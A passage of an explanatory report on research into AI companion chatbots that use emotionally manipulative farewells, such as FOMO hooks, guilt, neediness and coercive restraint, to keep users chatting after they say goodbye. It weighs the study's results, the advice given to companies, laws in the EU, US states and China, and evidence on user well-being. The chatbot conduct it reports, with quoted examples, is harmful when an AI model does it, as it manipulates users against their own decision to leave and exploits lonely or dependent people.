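Participants also rated how emotionally manipulative, how polite, and how positive or negative the message seemed. They rated all five tactics, including the FOMO hook, as more manipulative than the control.

Participants detected some of the manipulation here, which complicates De Freitas's remark to Karpas about how poorly people detect it. But they were reading a single exchange with a question about manipulation beside it, and someone in a real conversation has no such prompt.

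In the mediation analysis, perceived manipulation helped explain all four outcomes for every tactic. It was the only one of the three ratings that explained why people thought the company deserved to be sued. When the tactic was coercive restraint or pressure to respond, a negative tone mattered about as much as perceived manipulation for churn intent and word of mouth.

The FOMO hook didn't raise churn intent overall, even though it seemed more manipulative than the control and people who saw more manipulation were more inclined to leave. Something else about the hook must have offset the suspicion. De Freitas and his colleagues suggest it was the hook's polite, positive tone, and the coldness of the control message may also have contributed. If they are right about the tone, the hook could make more users want to leave once they learn to recognise it, because they would grow more suspicious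 while its tone stayed the same.

The researchers didn't randomly assign these perceptions, though. Someone who dislikes the idea of AI companions might call any reply manipulative and also say they would quit.

### Comparing the costs with the gains

De Freitas and his colleagues write in their abstract that the tactics that extend usage also raise churn intent, negative word of mouth and perceived legal liability. That is true of coercive restraint and emotional neglect, and partly true of pressure to respond. But the FOMO hook, which kept people in the chat longest, for 82 extra seconds, produced no measured increase in any of the three.

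Emotional neglect was the worst tradeoff for a company. It kept users 26 seconds longer but raised churn intent by 24 points, while premature exit kept them about as long and raised churn intent by only two. Yet emotional neglect was the second most common tactic in the audit, so the companies either hadn't compared the tactics this way or hadn't chosen them deliberately.

Seconds of chat and points of churn intent can't be compared directly, but a made-up example gives a sense of scale. If someone who uses an app for 15 minutes a day quits for a month, the company loses 27,000 seconds of use, about as much as it would gain from 1,000 emotionally neglectful goodbyes or 330 FOMO hooks. A FOMO hook that made one in every 300 users quit for a month would therefore lose the company more time than it gained. The third experiment measured no penalty for the hook, but it could not have detected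 such a small effect, since its margin of error for the hook's effect on churn intent was about six points either way. Its result therefore doesn't show that the company gains overall from using the hook.

The churn ratings are also stated intentions about an imaginary app. Participants had no account to cancel, subscription to lose or months of conversations to leave behind. A devoted user might forgive a needy message that would put off someone new to the app, or might find it more upsetting. The Reddit complaints are real word of mouth, but they came from a few people who chose to post.

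The legal ratings are weaker still. The researchers had meant to combine the two questions into one measure, but they analysed them separately because the answers were barely correlated. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of questions captures the same thing, was 0.28, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. For two questions, an alpha that low implies a correlation of about 0.16. Judging by the control scores, the answers may have diverged because people tended to hold the company responsible for what its chatbot wrote, even when the message was harmless, but few thought it should be sued for that. The ratings are also the opinions of people without legal training, so they don't measure a company's actual legal exposure.

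### The advice to companies

De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that companies should seriously consider whether to keep using these tactics, or at least "consider maybe only using some of them rather than others". His co-author's employer, msg global, recommends on its page, under "Responsible AI Design", "positive, polite, curiosity-driven prompts" over coercive or guilt-inducing ones.

This advice follows from the data if the goal is to avoid a backlash, but it is hard to defend as advice on responsible design. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is polite and driven by curiosity, and it did more than any other reply to keep users talking when they wanted to leave. A company that followed the advice could drop the replies users resent and still use the one that is most effective at keeping them from leaving.

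"Curiosity-driven" could also mean something more innocent, such as a chatbot taking an interest in the user. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), which tested Replika with simulated users, found that the chatbot expressed curiosity more often than any other emotion, and that this appeared to keep conversations going. But msg global also describes FOMO and premature exit as comparatively low-risk ways to increase engagement, and it recommends them or at least doesn't object to them.

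De Freitas and his colleagues acknowledge in the paper that subtle tactics are tempting for companies and concerning for regulators for the same reason. By August 2026, De Freitas was placing more emphasis on the concern for regulators. He told Karpas that tactics people don't notice are perhaps "particularly pernicious", and that regulators might want to define which imperceptible ones are acceptable.

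### What the law covers

The researchers argue that manipulative farewells fit existing legal definitions of dark patterns, designs that steer users to act in the company's interest and against their own. They cite US Federal Trade Commission staff, who in 2022 described dark patterns as "obscuring, subverting, or impairing consumer autonomy", and the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques.

The FTC phrase comes from a staff report, which is not law, but the agency has acted against a similar practice. Chen and Hiniker describe how dating platforms sent teasers such as "someone likes you" to bring users back or sell them subscriptions. Match Group, one of those companies, came under a permanent FTC order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires easier cancellation. A FOMO hook resembles those teasers, but it is deceptive only if the chatbot has nothing more to say.

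The EU AI Act's binding ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. *Article 5* bans manipulative techniques only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The researchers mention the techniques but not the harm. The Act's recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains significant harm in terms of important adverse effects on health or finances. Another 82 seconds of chat would rarely qualify, though repeated pleas that kept a dependent user awake every night might.

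Lawmakers extended the ban to cover harmful effects as well as aims, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so a company can't escape it just by showing that it never intended the harm. That could matter here, because De Freitas and his colleagues don't know whether developers wrote the manipulative goodbyes into the chatbots' instructions or the goodbyes emerged from training. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* tell chatbot providers to build in safeguards, but also call for a narrow reading of the prohibitions, because violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

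In 2025, New York and California became the first US states to pass laws aimed at companion chatbots. The laws deal mainly with disclosure, which means telling users that they are talking to software, and with how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Neither law has a specific rule about replies to a goodbye. Karpas found the same emphasis on disclosure in most of the hundreds of state bills that followed. Disclosure wouldn't have helped the participants in the first two experiments, who already knew that Jessie was an AI.

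Two newer state laws cover goodbyes, but only for minors. Washington's requires operators to take reasonable measures against chatbots that simulate "distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment" when a minor wants to leave, as Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* explains. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the IAPP's *A View from DC*. Oregon's law bars messages that simulate emotional distress when a minor wants to end a conversation. It applies when an operator has reason to believe the user is a minor, while Washington's generally applies when the operator knows, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

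Both provisions describe emotional neglect almost exactly. They fit the FOMO hook poorly, because a chatbot that says it has one more thing to tell the user isn't expressing distress. Washington's list of manipulative techniques is not exhaustive, so a court might still count the hook as manipulative. But the lawmakers' examples are closest to the tactics that users dislike.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, come closest to protecting a user's ability to leave, and they cover adults. Providers must offer convenient ways to exit, including typed keywords. Once a user asks to exit, the provider must promptly stop the service and may not obstruct the exit "through continued interaction", according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). That wording doesn't depend on the reply's tone, so it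 could cover a FOMO hook. It is unclear whether "I'm going to head off now" counts as a request to exit or only as conversation.

*New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) quotes a law school dean who expects the rules to push companies away from "high user stickiness". The fines alone may not do that, since they are capped at about $30,000 even when someone has been harmed, but the authorities can also order a provider to shut down the service. Latham & Watkins think the rules are unlikely to reach providers based outside China.

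So far, companion companies' best-known legal troubles have had causes other than manipulative goodbyes. Browning (2026), in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, describes how Google and Character.AI settled with a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide, and how Italy fined Replika's developer €5 million for breaking data protection law.

### Whether more engagement is good for users

None of the three experiments measured well-being. The FOMO hook kept people talking without raising their expected enjoyment, which is a reason to doubt that the extra time did them much good. But nobody asked them later whether they were glad they had stayed. A minute and a half is a small loss for most people. The bigger concern is an app doing this every night to someone who is lonely or short of sleep.

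De Freitas's earlier finding that AI companions reduce loneliness doesn't show that longer chats help more, especially when the user has tried to leave. The participants in that research whose conversations he reused for the farewell study talked to a chatbot for a fixed 15 minutes a day for a week. The researchers attributed the benefit to feeling heard, and a chatbot that resists a goodbye doesn't respond well to what the user has just said.

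Other evidence of benefits has similar limits. Browning cites a Stanford survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which more than 63% said the app had reduced their loneliness or anxiety. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how the students, 90% of whom were lonely, would have fared without the app.

The evidence of harm is no more conclusive. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which investing in an AI relationship drew time and energy away from other people, but only for some groups. Engagement figures can't show whether users are harmed, since a company tracking engagement would also have counted the long conversations in the 2026 analysis of delusional chat logs as a success.

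The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* describes research in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. People this attached may get more comfort from a conversation, but they may also find it harder to ignore a plea to stay.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the lack of natural endpoints among the features that can make relationships with AI companions harmful. A friend eventually gets tired or has to go to work, but a chatbot can continue for as long as the user does. Often the conversation ends only when the user decides to stop, and a manipulative farewell works against that decision.

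The audit offers a little evidence that companies can operate without manipulative farewells. Flourish, which produced none, is a public benefit corporation and was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium add-ons at the time. But Chai had the lowest rate of the other five even though it carried advertising and sold add-ons, so a company's business model doesn't fully determine how its chatbot says goodbye.
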